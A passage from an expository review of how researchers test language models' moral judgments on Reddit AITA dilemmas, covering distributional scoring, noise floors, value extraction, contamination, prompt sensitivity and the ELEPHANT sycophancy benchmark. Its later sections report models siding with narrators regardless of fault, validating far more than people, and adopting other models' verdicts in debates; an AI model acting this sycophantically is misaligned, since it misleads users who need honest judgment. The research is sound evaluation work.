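In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) built the most developed test of full distributions, the Moral Dilemma Dataset, from AITA. They collected all 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and the 684,360 direct replies to them, and kept only the YTA and NTA verdicts. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each story without the forum's typical language. After discarding every retelling that still looked like an AITA post, they had 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

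Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Russo and colleagues state that each post had replies from 42 people on average, but their totals give about 30. They also put YTA and NTA at 98.6% of all comments, whereas these two labels made up only 84–87% of the verdicts in the older collections. For the final dataset, they report 63% YTA and 27% NTA, but the preprint, *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), has these percentages reversed. The preprint's order is more plausible, since the forum usually finds narrators not at fault, but both versions add up to only 90%. The main results do not depend on these totals because they use the verdicts on each dilemma, but anyone who needs the overall rate of blame should recalculate it from the data.

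The dataset also contains more disagreement than one might expect. Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands by consensus, from 0.5–0.6 to 0.9–1.0, and each band contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. An unselected sample of posts would be unlikely to be spread so evenly across the bands, but the paper doesn't mention balancing them. An average score on this dataset may therefore differ from the average on ordinary AITA posts.

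### Comparing shares of verdicts

Russo and colleagues treat NTA as "acceptable" and YTA as "unacceptable". They ask the model about each dilemma as many times as there are human judgments, using a setting that lets its answers vary. The score for a dilemma is

Δ = | share of commenters who answered "acceptable" − share of model replies that answered "acceptable" |

and the overall score is the average of Δ across all dilemmas. A score of 0 means that the shares match exactly. This is a measure of distributional alignment, because it compares the spread of verdicts instead of checking one answer.

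In the thread with 40 commenters, 28 cleared the narrator, a share of 0.70. Suppose a model clears the narrator in 38 of 40 replies, a share of 0.95. Scoring by majority would mark the model right, because most commenters and most of the model's replies chose NTA. The distributional score is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25, because 30% of the commenters blamed the narrator, but only 5% of the model's replies did.

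OpenAI's o1, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini were the best single models, with average differences of 0.23 to 0.25. Three Claude models from Anthropic scored between 0.29 and 0.33, and the other four models between 0.31 and 0.34. A panel that drew its replies from several models did best, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a certain age and gender did not help (0.29), and neither did using profiles based on commenters' past activity (0.27). All the models were released by early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

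Two simple programs give a baseline for interpreting a difference of 0.25. The five bands are equally full, so the average consensus level in the dataset is about 0.75. A program that always gave the majority verdict would therefore miss the human share by 0.25 on average. A program that ignored the stories and split its replies evenly on every dilemma would also miss by 0.25 on average. The overall average doesn't distinguish the best single models from either program, but the results for disputed cases do.

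| Source of the replies | Average difference, all cases | Average difference, most disputed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always the majority verdict (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| An even split on every case (calculated) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| GPT models | 0.23–0.25 | 0.34 |
| Panel of models | 0.22 | about 0.30 |

The GPT models and the panel matched people well when nearly all commenters agreed, and worse as consensus fell. On the most disputed dilemmas, they often kept giving the same verdict, usually "acceptable" according to the preprint. Their verdicts varied more than those of a program that always gives the majority verdict, but were much more one-sided than the commenters'.

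The measure also combines which side a model favours with how firmly it favours that side, though a researcher may want to separate the two. When Russo and colleagues used the setting that makes a model nearly always repeat its most likely answer, the difference for GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.25 to 0.34. The difference can rise even if the model still favours the same side, because the setting makes it give the other answer less often.

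### The noise floor

Even a model that matched the public perfectly would not score 0. Two groups of 32 commenters from the same forum will usually differ a little by chance when they judge the same post. The average size of this difference is the *noise floor*, and a model cannot be expected to score below it.

The calculation needs only the share of people who would answer "acceptable", *p*, and the number of judgments in each group, *n*. The average difference is approximately

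0.8 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.75 and *n* = 32, the result is about 0.09. It rises to 0.10 when opinion is evenly divided and falls to about 0.04 when 95% agree. The average across the cases in the Moral Dilemma Dataset is about 0.08, so the difference between two groups of commenters is roughly a third of the best models' difference of 0.23 to 0.25.

Adding more dilemmas makes the average more precise but does not lower the noise floor. Only more judgments per dilemma can lower it, and halving it takes four times as many. A test with 128 judgments per dilemma would have a floor of about 0.04. A typical Scruples post has eight judgments, and if the model also answers eight times, the floor would be about 0.17 at *p* = 0.75. Chance could then account for most of a moderate difference between a model and the forum.

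Russo and colleagues propose a method for narrowing the gap, called *dynamic moral profiling*. Before each reply, the researcher gives the model a different set of weighted values and tells it to judge by them. A program draws these values at random, in proportion to how often commenters mention them when discussing the same topic. With this method, the average difference fell from the panel's 0.22 to 0.08, which equals the noise floor. By this measure, the model's replies would be as close to the commenters as a second group of commenters would be.

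Random values might bring the model closer to people on disputed cases simply by making it less consistent. But profiles drawn in the same way from the six broad themes of moral foundations theory produced no improvement, so the content of the values seems to matter. The figure of 0.08, however, came from the best of five settings that the researchers tried on the dataset. On 300 further dilemmas, the difference was 0.11, still a large improvement on the panel's 0.24.

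The fall from 0.31 to 0.05 that Russo and colleagues report for the most disputed dilemmas is harder to accept. Even if a model's underlying tendency matched the human share exactly on every dilemma, the share in 32 independent replies would differ from it by about 0.07 on average. Pooling replies from several runs before the comparison could give a lower figure, but the researchers do not describe doing so.

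### Finding values in written reasons

Commenters also explain their verdicts, and those who reach the same verdict may have different reasons. Two people can agree that a man isn't wrong to refuse to pay for his brother's degree, one because the man has children to support and the other because adults should pay their own way. To compare many such reasons, Russo and colleagues converted them into a list of values.

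1. An existing language model, Value Kaleidoscope, read every human and model explanation and wrote down the values in it. This produced 3,783 different expressions, many of them as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael".
2. Another program converted each expression into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped expressions with similar numbers. There were 73 groups.
3. GPT-4o-mini named the groups, removed duplicates and moved expressions that seemed to be in the wrong place.
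4. Five research assistants revised the result, and four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

The ten most common values in the models' explanations made up 81.6% of all the values in them, while the ten most common in people's explanations made up only 35.2%. Nine values appear in both top tens, so the models' explanations used familiar values but concentrated far more on a few of them than people's did. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the values in the models' explanations and 5.5% of those in people's.

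These percentages depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries between values. The automatic grouping scored only 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how well separated the groups are, so the groups overlapped heavily. The final list still has separate entries for care, compassion and nurturing, and for welfare and well-being. If people use all of these words and models use only one or two, the models will seem to hold fewer values when they may only have a smaller vocabulary. The published list also has 59 names instead of 60. It omits honesty, which is in both top tens, and self-care and protection, which the researchers elsewhere name as values that models neglect.

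For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues also calculated how evenly the explanations were spread over the values, on a scale from 0 (a single value) to 1 (all values equally common). People scored 0.57 and models 0.46, a much smaller gap than in the top-ten figures. Part of the top-ten gap may arise because people appeal to different values from one dilemma to the next, while models return to autonomy and care.

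### How reliable automatic moral labels are

The research assistants' check of the groups of expressions does not show whether Value Kaleidoscope found the right values in the comments. Forum comments are often sarcastic or abrupt, while models write tidy explanations that name their principles. If Value Kaleidoscope misses more values in one kind of writing than in the other, it would make people and models look more different or more similar than they are.

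Results on a similar task show how uncertain such labels can be. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (Skórski and Landowska, 2025) tested how well language models detect the five themes of moral foundations theory in tweets and Reddit comments. It counted a theme as present if at least one human annotator had marked it. By that standard, every model missed more than half of the Reddit comments marked for loyalty or sanctity, and GPT-4o-mini missed about 90%. A smaller program trained for the task did better, but its F1 score for sanctity was still only 0.44 out of 1.

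The same two researchers soon obtained almost the opposite result. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), they used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and the probability that a theme was really present, rather than treating every mark as correct as they had before. The language models missed 19.4% of the themes on average, and the human annotators missed 52.7%. But the models raised more false alarms (16.1%, compared with 10.1% for people). Claude Sonnet 4, which appears in both studies, missed about 70% of the sanctity comments on Reddit in the first study and 8% in the second.

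Both standards can bias the results. Under the first, one annotator's careless mark becomes a theme that every model is expected to find. Under the second, the statistical model included the language model under test as an extra annotator, so its own answers helped determine what counted as correct. The Reddit comments had only three or four human annotations each, so one more had considerable influence. Researchers who use automatic moral labels should have people label a sample of the same text and report how the error rate changes with the rule for settling disagreements.

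Another approach is to have people and models choose their reasons from the same list, so that no program has to interpret free-text explanations. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, did this with 500 short cases from ETHICS, the test of common moral knowledge described earlier. Three people judged each case. On the cases about everyday morality, anyone who judged an act wrong also marked which of ten principles it violated, such as keeping promises or avoiding harm.

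The leading models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with the majority verdict in 88–89% of all cases. Their reasons matched people's much less often. Overlap was measured as the number of principles that two judges both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. On everyday morality, the average overlap between a person and a model was 0.35. But the overlap between two people was only 0.42, so most of the mismatch also exists among people. The leading models overlapped with each other far more, at 0.69. This result, obtained without Russo and colleagues' extraction method, supports their finding that models give a narrower range of reasons than people do. However, a fixed list of principles cannot reveal reasons that its designers left out.

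### Keeping memorised verdicts out of the test

All these comparisons assume that the model judges the story rather than recalling the thread. Researchers have tried to prevent contamination by choosing recent posts, changing the wording, removing recognisable stories and using material that was never published as text.

The simplest remedy is to use posts newer than the model's training data, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) aims to do with 2,939 AITA posts from early 2025. In their preprint, Russo and colleagues also note that their posts from late 2024 were newer than the training data of the GPT models. This protection is temporary because developers train later models on later text. By December 2026, a new model may well have been trained on posts from early 2025. A test that relies on dates therefore needs new posts regularly, and each new batch brings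 the risk of AI-written stories discussed earlier.

Rewriting an old post can make it usable again if the new wording no longer triggers a model's memory of the original. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) compares ways of altering the questions in five existing tests, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. It assesses each method on *fidelity*, roughly whether the altered test still measures the same thing, and *resistance*, whether prior exposure to the original no longer distorts the score. Small changes preserved fidelity but gave little resistance, and large changes did the reverse. The problem is likely to be worse for moral conflicts than for factual questions, because a paraphrase usually leaves a factual answer unchanged but may alter a detail that a verdict depends on, such as whether the narrator apologised before or after being caught.

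Russo and colleagues rewrote the posts heavily and tested whether the retellings preserved the stories. They randomly assigned 100 people to read either original posts or retellings and answer multiple-choice questions about them. Readers of the retellings chose the most common answer among readers of the originals 86–92% of the time. The questions covered the narrator's identity, the kind of conflict, the number of people involved and the main action, but not tone, excuses or the order of events. The researchers did not ask participants for verdicts, so the human judgments in the dataset are of the original posts, while the models judged the retellings. Retelling can change a model's verdict, as the next section explains.

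The retellings can also make it unclear whose behavior is being judged. In one of the published examples, a 16-year-old cashier does not know that the shop requires her to keep certain receipts. Her older sister, who is her supervisor, files a disciplinary report without giving the warnings that should come first. The family sides with the cashier, and the supervisor complains that her sister should not have involved them in a work matter. The model is asked whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable, but the main actor could be either sister. The forum commenters knew which one was asking. If they judged the cashier's behavior acceptable and the model judged the supervisor's unacceptable, they would be scored as disagreeing even though they took the same side in the quarrel.

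Even small edits introduce errors. Sharma and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change only the words that mark gender, such as pronouns and "husband" or "wife". In a manual check of 50 rewritten posts, the narrator's intended gender was clear in 92%. A heavier rewrite gives a model more chances to add, drop or soften something, and is harder to check because it has no single correct result.

After the rewriting, Russo and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling seemed to come from AITA, and kept only those for which it never answered yes. Only 7.2% passed this recognition filter, which removed more than 20,000 posts. The posts that passed may not be typical. A story about one contested act, such as refusing to lend a sister a wedding dress, is easy to recognise as an AITA post. Several of the published examples instead describe a long series of grievances with no single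 act to judge.

Another weakness of the filter is that it tests whether a model recognises where a post came from, not whether it remembers the post. A model can recognise a forum's style without having seen the post, or remember a story without recognising its source. The filtering also used only GPT-4o-mini, so it does not show what the other nine models would have recognised. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that no filter can remove all exposure to AITA. A more direct check would be to give each model only the post's title. If it predicted the verdict much better than a person could from the title alone, memorisation would be a likely reason.

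Rewriting also creates a problem for a test based on human-written text. The verdicts in the Moral Dilemma Dataset come from forum users, but GPT-4o-mini wrote and screened the stories that the models read, and was then one of the models tested. A model might process prose in its own style more easily, or respond to it more favorably, and the published results cannot rule that out. However, releasing retellings let Russo and colleagues share the dataset without publishing anyone's original post.

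Material that exists mainly as sound, such as the Danish radio programme, does not need rewriting, but turning it into test items takes a chain of programs, each of which can make mistakes. Kostiuk and colleagues checked several of these steps and found, for instance, that the programs located the right part of the transcript 97% of the time. They checked the transcription on only five ten-minute passages, and they did not test whether the final agreement scores match human opinions of the same advice. Using audio replaces the risk of memorised answers with the risk of processing errors, which can at least be measured.

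None of these precautions covers everything that can happen once the test begins. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types of contamination and concludes that a private set of test questions addresses only one of them. Another type occurs during the test, so the designer cannot rule it out in advance. For example, an assistant with web access could search for a distinctive sentence in a post and find the thread with its verdict. Two outside coders who applied the five categories to published documents often disagreed, so the boundaries between the types are not yet settled. Even so, whoever publishes a score can state whether the model had web access.

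## Asking the model and recording its verdict

To put a test item to the model, the researcher has to choose how to word the instructions, what form the answer should take and how many attempts to allow. Each choice can change the verdict, sometimes as much as rewriting the story does.

### The choices behind one verdict

A researcher can ask for a label, such as YTA or NTA, or let the model reply as it would to an ordinary user. Labels are easy to count, but they limit what the model can express. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave fifteen models four options instead of two, adding a compromise and a response that reframed the problem. The new options substantially changed the pattern of choices. A test with only the original two would have recorded those models as taking a side.

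Yes-or-no questions are also hard to interpret, because a model that answers "yes" to "Do you approve?" may favour the action, the word "yes" or whichever option comes first. Huang (2026) studied this problem in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using twenty established dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. Asking the opposite question as well helps to separate the three. Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" in 60% of trials and yes to "Do you oppose?" in 70%. It favours the action in 60% of trials under the first wording, but in only the 30% where it answers "no" under the second. The difference, 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, is its bias towards "yes". Its position on the action is 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, on a scale from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour).

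Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its extended reasoning turned off, had a pull of −0.91, close to the largest possible pull towards "no". Most of it came from the word "no" (−0.70) and the rest from the order of the options (−0.21). Reversing the question does not reveal every bias. GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, had a pull of only −0.08 on this test, but when Huang used neutral letters as answers and balanced their order, it tended to agree with whichever proposition it was given, with a pull of 0.42. In an AITA test, such a model might agree both that the narrator is at fault and that the narrator is blameless.

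A model writes its reply one piece at a time, basing each piece on what came before, so if the verdict comes first, the written explanation cannot have influenced it. Some models also reason before they reply, but requesting this does not guarantee it. At the low-effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 did no reasoning before its reply in 99.1% of Huang's trials. Researchers therefore need to record both the setting and how much the model reasoned.

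The researcher can put instructions in the user's message, next to the story, or in the *system message*, where developers put standing instructions for an assistant. The researcher also sets the *temperature*, which controls how much a model's replies vary. At zero, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, which makes the test repeatable but doesn't show how close the second most likely answer was. At higher settings, the researcher has to ask several times. Even three identical replies are weak evidence that a verdict is stable, because a model that answers NTA 80% of the time and YTA 20% of the time will give three matching verdicts in 52% of cases.

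When a model gives free-form advice, researchers have to determine which verdict the advice amounts to. They usually use a second model for this, called an *automatic judge*, and its mistakes affect the results.

### Asking a base model

A base model only continues text, so it may not treat a request for a verdict as an instruction. Yang and colleagues gave base models posts in which the forum had blamed the narrator. The base version of OLMo 3 7B answered NTA on 99.7% of them, and the base version of SmolLM3 3B did so on 0.2%. Each model almost always gave the same label whatever the post said, so these figures don't measure how lenient or strict the models are.

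One remedy is to write a document in which a verdict would naturally come next. The researcher can show several other posts, each followed by "Verdict:" and a label, and then the new post followed by "Verdict:" alone. The examples should include each label equally often and in varied order, since the model may copy the most frequent or most recent label.

The other remedy is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose that after "Verdict:" it gives NTA a probability of 0.03 and YTA 0.01, with the rest spread over other words. NTA's share of the two labels is 75%. Suppose also that this share is 90% when the researcher leaves out the story. The odds in favour of NTA are 9 to 1 without the story and 3 to 1 with it, so the story made YTA more likely. Dividing the odds with the story by the odds without it gives 1 to 3, or a corrected NTA share of 25%.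 This method can find differences between posts even when the most likely label never changes.

To score answers, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added together the probabilities of variants such as "A" and "a", and for questions with two options they averaged the results over both orders of the options. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also presented each pair of situations in both orders. A researcher comparing a base model with the assistant made from it should score both in the same way. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) used the same multiple-choice scoring for 13 versions of models from five families.

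### Agreement with the forum, with other models and with itself

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 AITA posts from October 2022 to March 2023. They asked each model for one of the forum's five labels and a one-paragraph explanation, and ran every post three times (twice for GPT-4). The models are long out of date, but the study shows why a model's agreement with the forum should be reported separately from its consistency across repeated runs.

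The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Correcting for chance matters because the forum cleared the narrator in 76% of these posts. A model that answered NTA every time would get an alpha of only about −0.1.

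| Model | Agreement with the forum (α) | Agreement with itself (α) | Most common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.85 | NTA (75%) |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.21 | 0.65 | NTA (88%) |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | 0.89 | NTA (87%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 | NTA (55%) |
| Gemma 7B | −0.03 | 0.41 | NTA (61%) |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 0.37 | YTA (79%) |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.71 | NAH (39%) |

The models also agreed little with each other. The highest agreement score between any two was 0.33, for Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 Bison. In one post, the narrator had made her socially anxious sister go into a shop alone to ask for emergency contraception. Two models blamed the narrator, two blamed the sister, two blamed nobody and one blamed both. The forum's top commenter blamed the narrator because a lesson in confidence was not worth an unwanted pregnancy. Most of the models treated the post as a general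 question about social anxiety and did not take into account what the sister was trying to buy.

A model's verdicts can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, as with Mistral 7B. Sachdeva and van Nuenen read its explanations and found that it took the word "asshole" literally, judging whether anyone deserved the insult, whereas the forum uses the word only to assign fault. Its many NAH and ESH verdicts therefore reflect this literal reading at least as much as its moral standards. A prompt that asked who was at fault might have produced quite different results.

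As a group, the seven models tracked the forum's verdicts more closely than their individual scores suggest. When more models chose NTA for a post, a larger share of commenters chose it too, and the same was true of YTA.

### Changing the story and changing the question

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva then tested how easily a verdict changes. They took 2,939 posts from January to March 2025 and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, write eleven altered versions of each. Three versions had a *surface edit*, such as a removed sentence or an added remark about the weather. Two changed the *point of view*. One of these kept the first person but dropped the forum's language, and the other told the story in the third person, about "the main person". The remaining six versions added a *persuasive cue*, such as "Most people I talked to say I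 overreacted".

Four models gave 129,156 verdicts on the altered versions. They also judged every original three times, and the most common of the three verdicts became the reference. A verdict on an altered version *flipped* if it differed from this reference.

To measure how much models vary without any edit, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also asked for 15 verdicts on each of 200 original posts and calculated the *normalised entropy*:

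NE = −(1 / log *K*) × Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the number of possible labels (five), and *p*ₖ is the share of replies with label *k*. The result is 0 if all the replies match and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five labels. If a model answers NTA 12 times and YTA 3 times, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The sum is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, and log 5 is 1.61, so the entropy is 0.50 / 1.61 = 0.31. A split of 12 NTA and 3 NAH would also score 0.31, although neither label means the narrator is at fault. Entropy therefore measures how much a model's replies vary, but not whether the variation matters to the person asking.

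Average entropy ranged from 0.04 for GPT-4.1 to 0.16 for DeepSeek V3. Verdicts on posts with higher entropy were also more likely to flip after an edit, so repeating the original question gives some indication of which verdicts an edit might change.

The table shows how often verdicts changed. The last three rows come from a smaller test on 100 unedited posts, where only the way of asking changed.

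| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (any disagreement in three runs) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cue | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
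| Instructions in the system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Post alone, with no instructions | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55.0% |

Surface edits probably change a few verdicts in every hundred, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that they have little effect because the 7.5% flip rate lies within the 4–13% that the models change without any edits. The first row counts a post if any of three runs disagrees, while a flip compares one new verdict with the most common of three, so chance produces fewer flips. If a model's verdicts on a post vary between two options, the chance rate of flips is between one third and two thirds of the figure in the first row, or about 3–5.5% overall. For GPT-4.1, the flip rate of 7.3% exceeds even the uncorrected first-row figure of 3.9%.

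The effect of point of view is much larger than the noise, but some of it may come from the instructions and labels, which changed along with the story. The models chose among the forum's labels for the original posts, but among labels such as "Main_At_Fault" and "Others_At_Fault" for the third-person versions. New instructions alone can change many verdicts, as the last three rows show. A cleaner test would use the same neutral labels for every version.

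Persuasive cues sometimes worked against the narrator. One narrator had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models at first blamed nobody. When an edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across all posts, this kind of self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points.

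Verdicts that blamed only one side were also more stable than those that blamed both sides or neither. Across all the edits to the stories, NTA verdicts flipped 8.9% of the time and YTA verdicts 29.8%, but ESH and NAH verdicts flipped about half the time. Of all flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was to blame at all.

### When the model answers in its own words

To test the instructions more fully, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected another 14,400 judgments on 1,200 original and edited texts. Structured protocols, which ask for a label, produced matching verdicts in 67.6% of cases. In the paper's summary, only 35.7% of model–case pairs matched across "all three protocols", but this figure seems to include the replies given without instructions. In the detailed results, 59–68% of cases matched across the three structured protocols alone, depending on the model.

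The sample also had equal numbers of cases that GPT-4.1 first judged YTA, NTA, ESH and NAH. ESH and NAH verdicts are unstable and were far more common in the sample than they usually are on the forum, so the protocols would probably agree more often on ordinary posts.

Removing the instructions had the largest effect. When the models received only the post, the share of replies that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel seldom give it a list of labels, so verdicts collected with instructions may not reflect the replies users get.

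Some of that fall may come from the automatic judge, GPT-4.1-mini. On 59 replies, it chose the same label as one human rater only 48% of the time and the other 56% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 68% of the time. It also labelled 40% of the replies as having no verdict, compared with 15–19% for the raters. It agreed with people much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator. This study's free-text results are therefore more trustworthy on whether a reply blamed the narrator than on which of the five labels it fits.

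Huang had much better results with free text. Two automatic judges from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies and never assigned the same reply to opposite sides. This is probably because Huang described two courses of action and asked the model to state a decision, whereas van Nuenen and Sachdeva supplied only the story. Huang's judges also had only two sides to tell apart. An AITA test could likewise ask the model to say in its own words who, if anyone, was at fault.

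Letting a model reason before it answers made its verdicts only slightly more consistent across protocols. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols in 69.2% of cases with reasoning turned on, compared with 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 reached 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for the related V3. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones need to be tested separately.

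### Irrelevant feelings and other models' opinions

A model may receive a story along with other material, such as earlier messages. Shaw and colleagues tested whether irrelevant material affects the verdict by adding short anecdotes with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, for example about a picnic or a foul smell. They removed anecdotes about events that might excuse someone from a duty, such as the death of a relative.

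On 250 AITA posts, the anecdotes changed the probability of a verdict by an average of up to 28 percentage points, depending on the model and the label, but the changes had no consistent direction across models. The average treats rises and falls alike, so it shows instability but not a bias towards blame or leniency.

On simple cases with one clearly better action, adding unpleasant anecdotes lowered the probability that Llama-3.2-3B would choose that action by 30 points. Most of this drop came from adding any anecdote, since unpleasant anecdotes lowered the probability by at most 9 points more than neutral ones did in any model. The anecdotes' mood mattered more when the models judged short descriptions from the Norm Bank, where Gemma-3-4B was 53 points more likely to call an action wrong after unpleasant anecdotes than after neutral ones.

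Three of the four models in the main tests were very small, and GPT-4.1 was generally less affected, so these figures should not be taken as representative of today's leading assistants. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

Another model's opinion can also change a verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 disputed AITA posts for up to four rounds. In one format, two models answered at the same time and then read each other's replies. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 0.6–3.1% of these debates, while the other two changed theirs in 28–41%.

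In the other format, the models took turns, and GPT-4.1 often adopted the previous model's verdict. When Claude spoke first, the two agreed in the first round almost 90% of the time, compared with 66% when they answered separately and about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Whether GPT-4.1 seems stubborn or compliant therefore depends on whether it answers simultaneously or second, and models that see each other's answers don't give independent opinions. The researchers ran each experiment once, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the outcome for any single post.

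### Does instability mean there is no disposition?

One could conclude from these results that the models have no settled moral disposition to measure. The strongest evidence is that moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system message changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts on the unedited posts, even though it added no information about the quarrel. Shaw and colleagues connect such findings with *situationism*, the view in moral psychology that small features of a situation often explain people's behaviour better than character does.

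But a different telling can also give a reasonable judge different evidence. A narrator who insists on having done nothing wrong reveals an attitude, and a third-person account may remove signs of regret. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that even their careful retellings may change how deliberate an act seems. Two reviewers agreed that all 100 altered texts they checked kept the central conflict. However, small changes of meaning are evidently hard to detect, since one reviewer marked unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, and going by these figures, they both marked only one text.

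This argument can explain many flips caused by retelling, but not those caused by moving the instructions or adding a remark about the weather. Those are faults in the model or the test. They don't show that the model has no disposition, because the instability is concentrated in particular cases. NTA verdicts mostly survived edits to the story. Huang also found that models' positions on the twenty dilemmas were fairly stable across different rating scales and wordings, and that free-text decisions largely agreed with those positions (a median correlation of 0.87). In that study, the form of a yes-or-no question mattered most when the model was nearly undecided.

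*Do large language models rank moral values?* notes that the order and wording of questions also affect human moral judgments, and that researchers have not settled whether models are more sensitive than people. In *TPvG* (2026), which tested choices between money and avoiding harm, models kept £6.03 more on average when they made a series of decisions than when they made a single one, and people also kept more in a series.

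The evidence is consistent with models having firm tendencies in clear cases and weak ones in disputed cases, where how the question is asked can determine the verdict. Some tendencies may also be stable only within one format. For example, a model could reliably blame narrators when told to act as a judge and reliably comfort them when asked for advice. Both would be dispositions, but a test of one would not predict the other.

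A direct test of the retellings would be to show people the same versions. If their verdicts also changed about a quarter of the time when the account was in the third person, the retelling would have changed the evidence. If their verdicts hardly changed, the models would be at fault. Each person should read only one version, assigned at random, since someone who had read both might try to be consistent.

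### A minimum protocol

A researcher who wants to describe a model's disposition, and not just its answer to one prompt, should do at least the following.

1. **Repeat the question.** Run every post at least three times at a stated temperature above zero, and a random subset about 15 times. Each run should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones.
2. **Use at least two formats.** One can ask for a label, with the order of the options varied. The other should let the model state in its own words who was at fault, since that is closer to ordinary use. People should check a sample of the automatic judge's labels, and replies without a verdict should have their own category.
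3. **Report noise beside every effect.** Judge the unedited posts once more and count how often the new verdict differs from the reference, exactly as for the edited posts. For GPT-4.1, a change in point of view flipped 17.2% of verdicts, and chance alone would have flipped roughly 1–3%. The difference between these figures is the effect to report, along with how many flips changed whether the narrator was to blame.
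4. **Record the conditions.** Publish the full prompt, the place of the instructions, the exact model version, the date and the amount of reasoning the model actually did. Companies update their models, so a later researcher may otherwise be unable to tell whether a different result comes from the model or from the way of asking.

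## Testing whether the model sides with the storyteller

A model can give the same verdict every time a test is repeated and still judge badly, if the verdict is always that the person asking did nothing wrong. *Moral sycophancy* is siding with whoever tells the story, whatever that person did. One conversation cannot reveal it, because the person asking is sometimes in the right. Sycophancy about facts is easier to catch, because anyone can look up whether Nice is the capital of France, but not who is right in a quarrel.

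The forum's verdict shows which narrators most readers blamed, so if a model sides with many of them, that needs explaining. The comments show how people spoke to the same narrators, so the tone of the model's replies can be compared with theirs.

### How ELEPHANT works

The ELEPHANT benchmark uses both. Cheng and colleagues built it on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the value people draw from their self-image when they deal with others. One can protect someone's face by affirming that self-image (positive face) or by holding back from correcting or imposing on the person (negative face). The benchmark defines *social sycophancy* as protecting the user's face too much, and divides it into four dimensions:

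- **Validation:** the reply reassures the user about their feelings or point of view.
- **Indirectness:** the reply makes suggestions ("you might want to try") instead of saying what to do or what was wrong.
- **Framing:** the reply accepts the assumptions in the question without challenging them.
- **Moral sycophancy:** the model clears either party to a conflict, depending on which one is asking.

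A reply can count as validation without counting as moral sycophancy, for example if it calls a narrator's anger understandable and then blames him for shouting.

The prompts come from four datasets. The first has 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, with human answers. The second is the set of 2,000 YTA posts and top-voted comments described earlier. The third has 3,777 statements from the forum r/Advice that take something for granted, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The fourth has 1,591 pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides.

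For the first three dimensions, the test runs as follows.

1. The model replies once to each prompt in its own words.
2. GPT-4o, acting as an automatic judge, reads each reply and decides whether the behaviour is present.
3. The same judge labels the human replies.
4. The score is the model's rate minus the human rate. The r/Advice statements have no human replies, so an assumed rate of 50% takes their place.

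On the YTA posts, for example, GPT-4o validated 83% of narrators and the top commenters validated 7%, which gives a score of 0.76.

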